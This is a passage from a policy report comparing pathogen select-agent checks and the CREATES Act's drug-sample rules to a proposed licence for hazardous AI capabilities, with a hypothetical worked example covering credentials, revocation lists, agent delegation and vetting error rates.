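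The record on theft is encouraging. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping problems. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010, which also found no thefts and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. But would-be bioterrorists are rare, so there might have been few thefts even without the checks. An attacker also may not need to steal, since someone with some microbiological training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature.

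### Equal checks, but only for people with a laboratory

The FBI treats most similar applicants alike in its part of the process. It checks a junior technician and a famous professor against the same databases, and the same conviction would disqualify either of them. Applicants can also read the grounds for automatic refusal before they apply, which nobody hoping to become a trusted partner in 2026 could do.

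Nationality is the clearest exception. An Iranian doctoral student with a spotless record cannot work with anthrax until she becomes a permanent resident, while a Canadian colleague can. Officials may reasonably fear that a hostile government will pressure its citizens or their families, but the student is excluded for her nationality rather than her conduct. None of the 18 people restricted in 2024 were restricted on this ground, perhaps because laboratories know the rule and do not nominate anyone it covers. The FBI also automatically enrols all foreign-born applicants in an additional alert system run by the Department of Homeland Security, apparently including those who have since become American citizens.

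The larger barrier is that scientists need an institution to request the check for them. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a laboratory's designated official starts the request. An individual can register as a laboratory, but would need suitable premises, written plans and an inspection. Universities and government bodies made up 78% of registered laboratories in 2024.

This barrier makes sense for pathogens because live viruses can escape from a badly run laboratory and infect people nearby. The case for it is weaker with AI, since the provider keeps the model on its own computers. An AI authority could let independent researchers apply without an employer and ask them to secure their accounts and computers.

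Requiring scientists to work through an institution also gives employers discretion over access. If a laboratory decides that a scientist has no legitimate need for Ebola virus, or is unsuitable for Tier 1 work, the scientist cannot appeal to the federal government, because the government has not refused anything. Laboratories must have procedures for assessing suitability but largely set their own standards, so one might accept a person whom another would reject.

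The rules also slightly favour well-known scientists. Officials can speed up a check for "good cause", and the examples include "a short term visit by a prominent researcher". A less famous visitor with equally urgent work would find it harder to show good cause.

A scientist's approval to handle dangerous pathogens is easier to reuse than an explosives worker's clearance. Each person gets a permanent identification number, and a second laboratory can add an approved scientist without a new FBI check, but only while the first approval is active. Someone who leaves one laboratory before joining another may have to start again.

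The rules set no deadline for deciding on a person or a laboratory. When the checks were new, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that 3,855 applications were pending in November 2003 and that 628 of them had waited more than 45 days. The FBI reduced the total to 401 by June 2004. Registering a new laboratory can take far longer. Of the 15 applications officials handled in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, and one of the seven they approved had arrived in 2019. Some applicants may have caused the delay themselves by being slow to finish their buildings or paperwork.

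### What the rules cost research

In a 2010 *PNAS* study, Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how the laws of 2001 and 2002 affected research. They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, leaving out review articles and other work the rules did not cover, and compared the totals with research funding. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent. The table uses their figures as Morse reports them.

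| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella*, not on the list | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

An anthrax paper cost about $59,000 before 2002 and $333,000 afterwards. Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so something other than the new laws was raising costs. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves the cost per paper at about 3.7 times its earlier level for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

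Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because the government sharply increased spending on biodefence as it tightened the law, while *Klebsiella* research had no comparable boom. Some of the new money may have paid for buildings or vaccine development, which produce few papers. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. He worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he had some stake in defending them. But Dias and her colleagues also acknowledged weaknesses in their data.

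The rules did not drive scientists out of the field overall. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, more institutions took part, and new authors arrived, though many soon left. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. Most of the researchers Dias's team interviewed thought collaboration had grown, but they complained that paperwork and limits on sharing samples had slowed it.

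Survey results are similar. About 40% of the select agent researchers who answered a survey in 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered the FBI check the most effective part of the rules. Many also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. These surveys miss people who had already given up the work, and Morse notes that more than one prominent scientist publicly did so.

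Later research has not settled whether the rules held back biodefence. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) found only limited and mixed evidence that they had. Participation fell from more than 400 laboratories and 13,000 people at the end of 2012 to 230 laboratories and 8,902 people in 2024. Changes to the list of regulated agents may explain part of the decline, and the three laboratories that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

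### The trusted insider

The anthrax letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army vaccine researcher, had prepared and mailed them alone. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

The scientific evidence concerned a flask of spores that Ivins looked after. Investigators found several unusual genetic variants in the spores from the letters and searched for them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Only a few samples contained all the variants the FBI tested for, and investigators traced those to the flask. They also relied on other evidence, such as the unusual hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were posted.

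A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. It found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because the same variants might have arisen independently in another batch. The committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, so its doubts about how strongly the science supports the FBI's case do not clear him.

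If the FBI was right, a records check would probably have done little to stop Ivins. The current checks did not exist in 2001, but he went on working with anthrax for years after they began in 2003, so he presumably passed one. He had no serious conviction. He had a long history of psychiatric problems, but the rule covers court findings and commitment to an institution, not voluntary treatment. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded in 2011 that his medical records would have disqualified him from a security clearance if anyone had followed them up.

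The suspicion that the spores came from a federal laboratory influenced the Tier 1 rules on suitability and on reporting by colleagues, according to Morse. These rules could catch someone whose behaviour changes after he passes the FBI check. They also require employers to judge a person's mental state, which risks being unfair to people who are ill but harmless. Scientists who fear losing their jobs may avoid treatment or hide it, and then their colleagues will know less about the risk.

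An AI provider could monitor licensed users more closely than a laboratory can monitor its staff. A microbiologist can grow extra spores and leave no record except the time she entered the room, while the provider of a hosted model can keep every question a licensed user asks. Those records would make it easier to notice a vaccine researcher who began asking how to spread a disease, but they would not expose someone whose harmful questions looked like normal work.

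### Dangerous organisms that are not on the list

Laboratories can check a list in advance to see whether they need a licence, and officials can apply it to everyone in the same way. But a scientist may create something dangerous that isn't on the list. The American rules partly address this by also covering genetically modified versions of listed agents, and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Laboratories also need official approval before certain experiments, such as giving an agent resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. Officials received two requests for such experiments in 2024 and approved both.

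But someone could modify an unlisted virus until it was more dangerous than many listed ones, and the program would not cover it until officials changed the list. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the rules for viruses also cover only whole genomes, leaving out shorter sequences that may be dangerous. Other American policies cover some experiments with engineered pathogens, but Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that those policies applied only to institutions with federal funding. Huff tries to close this gap by proposing to vet scientists by what their work could lead to.

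Canada combines the two approaches. It requires a licence for potentially dangerous research on pathogens, including new engineered ones, and keeps stricter rules for a list of agents already known to be dangerous. To get the licence, an institution must assess the risks of its work and explain how it will control them. This covers more threats than a list alone, but it makes it harder to treat laboratories with similar plans equally, because experts can disagree about how dangerous an organism that does not yet exist would be.

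An AI licensing law would face the same choice. If it named particular models, everyone would know when they needed a licence, but the list would be out of date as soon as a provider released something stronger. Covering any model "capable of serious harm" would avoid this, but users and providers would have to guess what the phrase meant. A test with a published pass mark could solve both problems, for example by requiring a licence for any model that completes a certain share of a fixed set of hacking tasks. The executive order of June 2026 took roughly this approach to decide which models to review, but it classified the tests, so outsiders cannot check the result.

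### Lessons drawn for AI developers

Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the pathogen rules for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to draw lessons for AI regulation. They concluded that the program had probably reduced risk. By 2016 it had suspended or revoked about ten registrations, at a time when only about 300 laboratories were registered, and by late 2021 it had prevented about ten hazardous experiments. Some applicants also never got through the first inspection. This is good evidence that inspectors found real problems, but it cannot show how many accidents or attacks would have happened without them. The study also relied on interviews with three former CDC officials, who may have viewed the program favorably because they had worked for it.

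The study's recommendations are mainly about companies that build AI. Its first lesson is that a licence can apply during research, before anyone releases a product, without covering low-risk work. A laboratory needs permission to keep anthrax even if it never plans to sell anything made from it, and a developer might similarly need permission to train a very powerful model. This is an argument for licensing developers rather than users.

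The program also shows that government inspectors can understand advanced technology if they receive continual training and outside advice. It does its own inspections rather than delegating them to private auditors. Anderson-Samways and Acharya warn that this would be harder to copy for AI, because governments have struggled to hire people who know the field.

They also recommend combining checklists for known dangers with case-by-case assessment of uncertain ones. An authority could apply both to users by checking every applicant's identity and criminal record against a fixed list, and examining the proposed work only when someone wanted an especially dangerous capability. The pathogen program already makes a similar division between ordinary and Tier 1 agents, though it leaves the closer examination of people to their employers.

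Anderson-Samways and Acharya doubt that anyone can reliably assess the most uncertain risks, and suggest that governments may need to slow or pause AI development until better methods exist. The equivalent for users would be to withhold a new capability from everyone until testers understood it. That would treat all applicants alike, but it would also deny the capability to people trying to build defences against it.

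## Drug samples: a safety authorisation that obliges the seller to sell

In the United States, the CREATES Act of 2019 (Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples) lets companies that want to copy a brand-name medicine compel its maker to sell them samples. If the drug is dangerous, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first decides whether the company can test it safely. Registration gives no such power to a pharmacy that wants opioids from a wholesaler, or to a laboratory that wants anthrax from another laboratory. Of the regimes discussed so far, the CREATES Act comes closest to pairing a user licence with a duty to serve.

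### How brand companies withheld samples

The maker of a *generic*, a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug, does not have to repeat the original clinical trials. It generally has to show that the copy works the same way in the body, usually through a study comparing the two drugs, so it needs samples of the original. FDA's *How To Obtain a Covered Product Authorization* (2022) explains that developers can often buy these from wholesalers, but not when the brand company restricts distribution. Some companies do this by choice, and others because FDA requires a safety programme called a *REMS* (risk evaluation and mitigation strategy), which may, for example, allow only specially certified pharmacies to dispense the drug.

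*Overview*, a set of FDA training slides by Coleman, reports that some brand companies argued that a REMS prohibited them from selling samples, or that they had no obligation to sell. They had a strong motive to look for such arguments. *A Canary in the Coal Mine* (Kades, 2021) reports that a generic on average takes 90% of the market within a year, and that prices eventually fall to roughly 15% of the brand's.

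In one long dispute, the seller had both a commercial motive and a real safety concern. Celgene sold thalidomide and a related drug, lenalidomide, as cancer treatments. The generic drug company Mylan sued Celgene in early April 2014, alleging that it was using the REMS as a pretext for refusing to supply samples, and had kept refusing even after FDA found Mylan's safety plans acceptable (Karst, 2014, *Another REMS Antitrust Lawsuit*).

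Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, so a careless tester could do terrible harm. According to an article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Celgene did sell to generic companies that documented how they would prevent fetal exposure and limit the risk to Celgene's business and reputation, including from lawsuits. The article says Mylan declined to provide the information Celgene wanted. Mylan told the court that selling to it posed no "additional risks".

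Mylan's case against Celgene lasted five years and ended without a decision on who was right. In June 2014 the FTC (2014), the federal competition agency, told the court that misusing a restricted distribution programme to block generics could violate antitrust law. *New Jersey District Court Issues First Written Opinion in REMS Antitrust Litigation* (Karst, 2015) reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in December 2014. In November 2018 Saiber (2018), one of Mylan's law firms, announced that she had refused to end the case before trial. Celgene paid $62 million to settle in July 2019, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Celgene resolves cancer drug antitrust case with Mylan* (2019).

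Antitrust law was a weak remedy partly because, as Kades explains, some courts hold that a company's refusal to deal with a competitor can be illegal only if it ends an existing relationship. A generic company asking for its first samples has no such relationship. The FDA could write to the brand company confirming that a sale would not break the drug's safety rules, but the letter did not oblige the company to sell. The Association for Accessible Medicines (2014), which represents generic makers, says Congress considered a duty to sell in 2007 and again in 2012 but dropped it both times.

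### From application to delivery

The safety check in the CREATES Act applies only to drugs whose FDA safety programme, or REMS, restricts how people may prescribe, dispense or use them. The generic developer asks FDA for a *covered product authorisation*. If it plans to test the drug on people, it must submit study protocols, consent forms and information for participants, and show that they offer protection comparable to the drug's REMS. If it plans no human trials, it must agree to any conditions FDA considers necessary.

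Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, FDA "shall" authorise, within 120 days, a developer that meets these terms. Officials keep some discretion, since they judge what is comparable and may add requirements for human trials. But the Act does not require them to consider whether the country needs another supplier, the issue that kept Lyle Craker from growing research cannabis.

If a developer's plans fall short, FDA explains why, and the developer can apply again, which gives FDA another 120 days to decide. The Act has no appeals procedure for a refusal, and a developer does not get its authorisation automatically if FDA misses the deadline. FDA had a shorter target for the older letters, aiming to issue 90% of them within 60 days, according to Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020).

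The developer then sends the authorisation to the brand company with a written request for samples. The authorisation states that the sale will not violate the REMS, so the company can no longer refuse by claiming that it would. The company must deliver the samples within 31 days of receiving both documents.

The Act requires the sale to be on "commercially reasonable, market-based terms", which it defines as a nondiscriminatory price no higher than the drug's wholesale list price, on-time delivery, and "no additional conditions" imposed by the seller. A company in Celgene's position could no longer require the developer to give assurances about the company's reputation. The developer, not the seller, decides how much of the drug it needs for its tests.

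If the samples do not arrive, the developer can sue. The seller has three defences:

- Neither it nor its distributors had any stock or were making or marketing the drug.
- Its wholesalers were free to sell the drug to the developer and had enough of it.
- It made a proper offer within 20 days, and the developer did not accept within ten.

A court that finds for the developer must order the sale and make the seller pay the developer's legal costs. If the seller had no legitimate business reason for the delay, or disobeyed the order, the court must also award the developer a sum large enough to deter such refusals. The maximum is the seller's revenue from the drug between the missed deadline and the delivery. For a drug that earns $1 billion a year, a six-month delay could cost the seller up to about $500 million. The court can order the sale first and decide on the money later, so the developer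 does not have to wait for the whole case to finish.

In return, the Act protects the brand company from liability under federal, state or local law for the consequences if the developer fails to follow adequate safeguards while testing, transporting, storing or disposing of the drug. This addresses Celgene's worry about lawsuits. Drug wholesalers have no such protection when they sell opioids to a registered pharmacy.

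### Few refusals and few lawsuits

Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*, an article about the procedure FDA set out in 2022, reports 60 authorisations and only two denials since the Act passed. Those 60 may not all have led to a sale, but few developers seem to have needed to go to court. Cox (2024), in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, found only two lawsuits that cited the Act in its first five years. Both ended before a judge ruled on what the Act means.

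The first case concerned Galafold, a drug for a rare inherited disorder called Fabry disease. According to DLA Piper's *The Pharmaceutical Corner* (2021), the generic company Teva asked the drug's maker, Amicus, for two packs on 5 August 2020 and received them on 27 April 2021, almost nine months later. Meanwhile, Teva had asked for 25 more. Amicus offered two, and Teva sued on 13 July. Teva had dropped the case by early September. Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva's Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act* reports that Amicus had first agreed to supply the quantities Teva wanted. Teva got within about two months of suing what Mylan had failed to get from Celgene in five years.

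In the second case the seller sued first. NewLife Medicals asked Eisai for samples of its Alzheimer's drug, Leqembi. In a legal commentary, Swan reports that Eisai refused because it did not believe NewLife would develop its own version. Eisai alleged that NewLife meant to pass the samples to others, some in countries that had not approved the drug. In January 2024 Eisai asked a court in Delaware to declare that NewLife could not sue. It withdrew the case after the two companies talked, so no court has decided whether a seller may refuse a buyer whose purpose it doubts.

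Kades told the Senate in 2021 that the Act had "effectively eliminated" two delaying tactics. The Association for Accessible Medicines (2021) credited it with "meaningful progress" towards cheaper medicines. Both supported the law. But Cox, a lawyer who thinks it is unconstitutional, also reports that generic makers think refusals have stopped entirely or almost entirely.

Cox's less flattering explanation is that the penalty may frighten brand companies into supplying anyone who invokes the Act, including buyers who do not qualify. For most drugs, a buyer declares itself a developer, and the seller has no procedure for checking. Cox points out that almost no data exist on how many requests companies receive, how much buyers ask for or how long delivery takes. FDA used to publish a list of drugs that generic companies had trouble obtaining, but FDA's *Access to Product Samples* says it took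 the list down because the Act directs complaints to the brand companies and the courts.

The financial benefit is also uncertain. Public Citizen's *CREATES Act* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the law would reduce federal spending by $3.9 billion over ten years, but nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the actual savings.

A sample lets a developer start testing, but the seller can still delay the generic. RTTNews' *Amicus Therapeutics Settles Galafold Patent Litigation With Teva* reports that a patent settlement will generally keep Teva's generic Galafold off the American market until 30 January 2037. Kades describes other ways to hold back competitors, such as paying them to delay or switching patients to a slightly altered product shortly before the generic arrives. Sellers can also delay the samples themselves. Hogan Lovells' *Key considerations for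 responding to a CREATES Act request* advises brand companies that they can reject a request if it lacks a required detail, such as the delivery address.

### What would carry over to AI

Congress wrote the Act for medicines, and the lawyers and officials quoted above discuss it only as drug law, so applying it to AI is an inference from how the statute works. Its central bargain should carry over: a public body sets the safety conditions, the seller may not add its own, each has a deadline, and the seller is not liable for the conduct of a buyer it had to accept. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not refuse a licensed applicant for contributing too little to the wider security community.

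The safety judgement would be harder for an AI authority than it is for FDA. FDA has decided which drugs need a REMS and what precautions each one requires, so its staff can compare a developer's plan with an existing standard, and they mainly have to prevent accidents. An AI authority would have to write its standard from scratch, and its worst applicants would lie. The Leqembi dispute involved a suspicion that a buyer had lied about its purpose so it could pass the drug to someone else, and the Act gave the seller no quick way to have an official investigate.

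That makes the heavy penalty riskier for AI. If Anthropic could lose months of revenue from its best model for wrongly refusing one customer, it might serve anyone who threatened to sue. A brand company that supplies a doubtful buyer usually loses a few packs of pills, but an AI provider that serves one might equip a criminal to attack hospitals. The penalty would be safe only if the provider could confirm the authority's approval of the customer, for example with a portable credential. An AI law should not copy the part of the Act that lets buyers vouch for themselves.

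The protection from liability would also need to be narrower. It makes sense to excuse a brand company from whatever the buyer does with its samples, because the company cannot see what happens to them after shipping. AI access continues for months on the provider's own computers, so the same clause could protect a provider that watched a licensee break into a water company and did nothing. The protection should cover only the decision to serve a licence holder. The provider would also need permission to suspend a customer in an emergency. The Act needs no such provision because a sale of samples is over once they arrive.

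AI licensing could not let the buyer decide the quantity. Drug tests use a limited number of pills, but a security firm could run a model continuously on thousands of programs, using computing power that other licensees need. AI licensees could instead have a right to the same prices and usage limits as the provider's comparable customers. This right would be difficult to apply to a model that the provider sells only to a few partners, since it may have no list price for comparison.

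The Act's treatment of shortages is more useful. The duty to sell does not apply to a drug during its first six months on FDA's shortage list, unless FDA decides that applying it would help ease the shortage. FDA keeps the list, so a brand company cannot escape the duty just by claiming to have run out. A public body could similarly check a provider's claim that it lacks the computing power to serve more licensees. But six months is a long time in AI, and a complete exemption would let the provider give all its scarce capacity to the customers it preferred.

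The timetable is also too slow for AI. Authorisation and delivery can take 151 days even when everyone meets their deadlines. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 with GPT-6.2 in about the same time, between its release to the first partners in late June 2026 and the end of November. Because each FDA authorisation covers one drug, an AI authority that worked this way might approve a user for a model that was already out of date. The authority would do better to license the user for a capability, such as penetration testing, and let the licence cover later models that it puts in the same class.

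The Act also forces companies to supply their direct competitors, something AI providers have resisted, as in the Windsurf dispute. Brand companies can tolerate this duty partly because patents still protect them, as Amicus's do until 2037. An AI provider may have no comparable protection against a licensee that trains its own model on the provider's answers. A fair compromise would require Anthropic to serve a rival's licensed security team on the usual terms, but let it forbid the rival from training models on Claude's answers.

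## How an AI user licence could work: a worked example with numbers

No government yet issues a licence to use a hazardous AI capability under published criteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists this as a gap for regulators, who have no binding system for verifying who uses AI models or orders synthetic DNA. The licence below is therefore hypothetical, and its terms and figures are invented. Laboratories and pharmacies already use similar digital permits to order dangerous DNA and controlled drugs, so most of the technology exists.

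### Permission to order dangerous DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, and a few sequences could help someone build a deadly virus. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, compares short pieces of each order with a database of hazards. Baum, Berlips and colleagues explain in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) how a scientist with a good reason can still get a flagged sequence.

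The scientist asks the local biosafety officer for an *exemption token*, a digitally signed file that lists the hazards the scientist may order. The officer's power to sign it comes from a chain of certificates. The foundation certifies a national authority, which certifies local officers, who certify heads of laboratories, who certify their staff. A DNA company's software can automatically follow the chain back to the foundation.

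A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine, for example, could get a token for dangerous bird flu that does not cover the strain behind the 1918 pandemic. Its staff prove their identity with a one-time code or a hardware key that costs $20 to $30, and the company ships the DNA only to the laboratory's registered address. Each exempted order also triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact, any of whom might spot an order that makes no sense.

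Few customers need a token. In a test on real orders from the United States, Europe and China, the system denied 0.41% of genes. An AI licence could likewise apply only to requests for hazardous capabilities.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in how parts of the system confirmed each other's identity, which a later version fixed. It also notes that a malicious buyer can avoid SecureDNA by using a company that does not screen, or by buying a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. People could similarly avoid an AI licence by using open-weight models. A token also does not guarantee equal treatment, because local officers decide who gets one and a DNA company can still refuse the order.

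### From DNA orders to AI models

*Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) presents a prototype, KYR-Bio, that extends this approach to AI. A human reviewer examines a researcher once and issues a portable credential, which the researcher can show to a DNA company, the operator of a biological AI tool or the owner of a synthesis machine.

Each provider's software runs the same checks. It confirms that the signature is genuine, that the issuer is on a trusted list, and that the credential has not expired or been revoked. It then confirms that the person presenting the credential is its holder and that the credential covers the requested use. The provider sees a pseudonym, the permitted uses, a trust level and an expiry date, while the researcher's full application stays with the issuer.

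American drug suppliers already make similar checks. DEA's *Controlled Substance Ordering System Subscriber Manual* (2025) describes the digital certificates that pharmacies and other registrants use to order the most tightly controlled drugs electronically. Under eCFR's *Requirements for recipients of digitally signed orders*, a supplier must check the signature, the certificate's expiry date, the list of revoked certificates and the customer's authority to order that drug.

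KYR-Bio passed all 22 of its verification tests, which included a revoked credential and a stranger presenting someone else's. Chew built it at a hackathon in April 2026, using fictional applicants and a simulated proof of identity. The tests therefore show that the software follows its rules, but not that reviewers would approve the right people. Each provider also applies its own policy after the checks, so it could still refuse a researcher with a valid credential. Chew leaves open who should issue credentials and how appeals should work, both of which a licensing law would have to settle.

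### Applying for the licence

Suppose Congress created an authority to license *exploit development*, which OpenAI and Anthropic now reserve for their higher tiers. Dana, an imaginary freelance security tester, wants to use it on her clients' systems. The authority must license her if she meets five published conditions:

- She proves her identity.
- She has no conviction for computer crime in the past ten years and has not lost a licence in the past five.
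- She is not on a government sanctions list.
- She shows skill in one of four ways: a recognised certificate, credit for a publicly catalogued flaw, a past client's confirmation of her work, or a practical exam.
- She uses a hardware key and a computer that meets a published security standard.

The exam lets people qualify without an employer or well-known clients. Nothing on the list depends on how useful Dana's work is to the wider industry or which company she might compete with.

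The authority has 30 days to decide. If it refuses, it must tell her which condition she failed, and she can appeal to a reviewer outside the authority. If it misses the deadline, she gets temporary access to the model in a practice environment where it cannot reach real systems. Full approval by default would be riskier. American gun dealers may generally complete a sale if the FBI has not answered within three business days. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) counts 3,139 denials in 2023 that may have come after the buyer had the gun.

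Dana's licence lasts two years and covers a class of capability, so she does not need a new one whenever a provider releases a model. It stays valid if she changes jobs. At renewal, the authority repeats the records check and asks for new evidence only if a condition has changed.

### Presenting it to a provider

The licence is a small computer file with a *digital signature*. The authority makes the signature by combining the text of the licence with a secret number, its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the licence has been changed, and forging a licence would require the private key.

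But a thief could copy the file, so the provider also needs proof that Dana is the person using it. Her hardware key holds a private key of its own, and the authority writes the matching public key into her licence. Logging in then takes four steps:

1. The provider sends Dana's computer a random number that it has never used before, together with the provider's own name.
2. Her hardware key signs both.
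3. The provider checks the authority's signature on the licence and Dana's signature on the random number. Someone with only a copy of the file would fail here.
4. The provider checks the expiry date, the permitted uses and the *revocation list*, which records the licences that the authority has cancelled or suspended.

The fourth step is necessary because a signature stays mathematically valid after the authority revokes the licence. Including the provider's name in the message prevents a fake website from collecting Dana's answer and using it elsewhere.

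The provider does not need Dana's passport, conviction record or list of clients. *AI Identity* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Dana could use one to prove that she holds a current licence for exploit development without giving her name or employer. Hiding her employer would also give the provider less opportunity to discriminate against a rival's staff. However, the provider may still recognise her from her payment details or her company's account.

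Once Dana is admitted, the provider must serve her on the same terms as comparable customers, and the law protects it from liability for doing so. Her licence shows that she may do this kind of work, but not that a particular bank has asked her to break into its systems. For each job, the client therefore signs a statement naming the systems and dates, and the model may attack only those systems on those dates. This limit works like the delivery address in SecureDNA.

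The provider keeps two kinds of record. The first records when Dana used her licence and for which permitted use, but not her questions, much as KYR-Bio does. The second contains her requests and the model's actions. Staff may open it only to investigate an alert, and the provider deletes it after 90 days unless there is a case. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests, as these records do, creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

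### Shared accounts, stolen keys and AI agents

The DEA ties each certificate to one person and one registration and forbids sharing the private key. An AI authority could do the same for a firm of twelve testers by giving each tester a separate credential under the firm's licence. If a tester left, the firm would have to report it quickly. The Code of Federal Regulations gives drug registrants six hours to report the departure of an employee with delegated power to sign orders.

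If a thief steals a key, the damage depends partly on how soon providers learn of it. The DEA lists a revoked certificate within 24 hours, or within six if the key may have been compromised. KYR-Bio's verifiers get a fresh list every five minutes and refuse everyone if they can't. Such a strict rule suits a model that can attack many systems in an hour, but a ten-minute fault at the authority would lock out every licensee at every provider. Drug suppliers may keep using a downloaded list until it expires. An AI authority could let providers do the same for a short time, which would reduce interruptions but give thieves slightly longer to use a stolen key.

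None of this stops a licensee from lending their key to someone else. *BioTIER* (2026) lists credential sharing, *spoofing* (pretending to be someone else) and the difficulty of verifying intent among the unsolved problems of restricting AI biology tools to verified scientists. A provider might notice if Dana's key were used in two cities at once, but a careful accomplice could avoid that.

More often, Dana will hand the work to an AI agent, software that carries out a long task with little supervision. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that identify the agent, the person it acts for and what it may do. Dana could issue one that expires after a day and covers only one client's website. The credential could never allow more than her own licence does, and it would stop working if the authority suspended her. The authority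 would also need to publish a limit on how many agents one licensee may run, because a thousand agents could do far more damage than one vetted person acting alone.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 200,000 people apply and 20 of them are dangerous. The authority's checks catch 60% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuse 1% of the harmless ones. They stop 12 dangerous people and admit eight, while refusing about 2,000 harmless applicants. More than 99% of the people refused are therefore harmless, even though the checks correctly admit 99% of harmless applicants. Most refusals will be mistakes like these whenever dangerous applicants are very rare, so appeals are essential.

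The table shows how the results change with other assumptions.

| Dangerous applicants caught | Legitimate applicants refused | Dangerous people admitted | Legitimate people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 16 | 800 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 8 | 200 |
| 60% | 1% | 8 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 5% | 4 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 20,000 |

Moving from the third row to the fourth stops four more dangerous people and refuses 8,000 more legitimate ones, or 2,000 for each dangerous person stopped. If each wrongful refusal costs $5,000 in lost work, stopping each additional dangerous person costs $10 million. That would be worth paying to stop someone with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, but not to stop a petty thief. The stricter test therefore makes sense only for capabilities that could cause mass harm.

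### One authority or five providers

Suppose there is no licence and five providers vet applicants separately, with the same 60% and 1% rates. A dangerous applicant has a 40% chance of getting past each one. If the providers' decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse him is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. An applicant who tries all five therefore has about a 92% chance of getting access from at least one, compared with 40% under a single licence. To match the single authority, each provider would have to catch about 90% of dangerous applicants.

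Legitimate applicants do much better with five providers, because almost none would fail all five checks. Under the single licence, the 2,000 people wrongly refused have no other way to get access.

Real decisions would not be independent. If all five providers search the same criminal records, they may all make the same mistake, such as approving a dangerous person who has no record or rejecting an innocent person who shares a convict's name. The next table assumes that the providers make the same decision about some share of applicants and decide independently about the rest.

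| Arrangement | Dangerous people admitted somewhere, out of 20 | Legitimate people refused everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| One licence | 8 | 2,000 |
| Five providers, all decisions independent | 18 | Almost none |
| Five providers, half of decisions identical | 13 | 1,000 |
| Five providers, 90% of decisions identical | 9 | 1,800 |

The security advantage of a single licence is therefore large only if providers judge applicants differently. It also shrinks if only one provider's model is good enough for an attack, since the attacker then has only one provider to apply to.

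An appeal gives both legitimate and dangerous people a second chance, but it can favour the legitimate ones if it considers new evidence. Suppose everyone refused by the authority appeals, and the reviewer admits 80% of the legitimate people and 10% of the dangerous ones. The number of legitimate people shut out falls from 2,000 to 400, while the number of dangerous people admitted rises only from eight to about nine. If only one in five of the legitimate people appealed, however, the reviewer would admit just 320 of the 2,000. The authority should therefore make appeals free and explain how to file one in every refusal.

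### What real background checks get wrong

The FBI's figures on gun buyers give some idea of how often a records check goes wrong. The FBI denied 116,587 sales in 2023 and received 22,615 challenges. It reversed 28% of the challenged denials, upheld 55% and had not resolved the rest by the end of the year. In 27% of the reversals, fingerprints showed that the criminal record belonged to someone else. Another 22% involved incomplete state records.

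The reversals equal about 5% of the year's denials. This is a rough guide to the error rate, because some challenges may concern earlier denials and some wrongly denied buyers never complain. Some reversals followed a pardon or the restoration of rights, so the original denial may have been correct. The share of denials that are wrong would be much higher for the AI licence in the example, mainly because a far smaller share of AI applicants than of gun buyers would really be ineligible.

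A wrongful refusal rate of 1% may be too pessimistic for a simple records check. The pathogen programme refused only about 0.4% of applicants in 2024, rightly or wrongly. A test that relied on an official's judgement of character could easily do worse.

The 60% catch rate has much less support. Officials can count the people they refuse, but they rarely learn which of the people they approved were dangerous. A trusted insider or a first-time attacker with a clean record would pass most checks, so the true rate could be nearer 20%. The calculation also leaves out attackers who never apply because they do not want to identify themselves. Including them would raise the licence's estimated benefit.

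### What providers can add by watching

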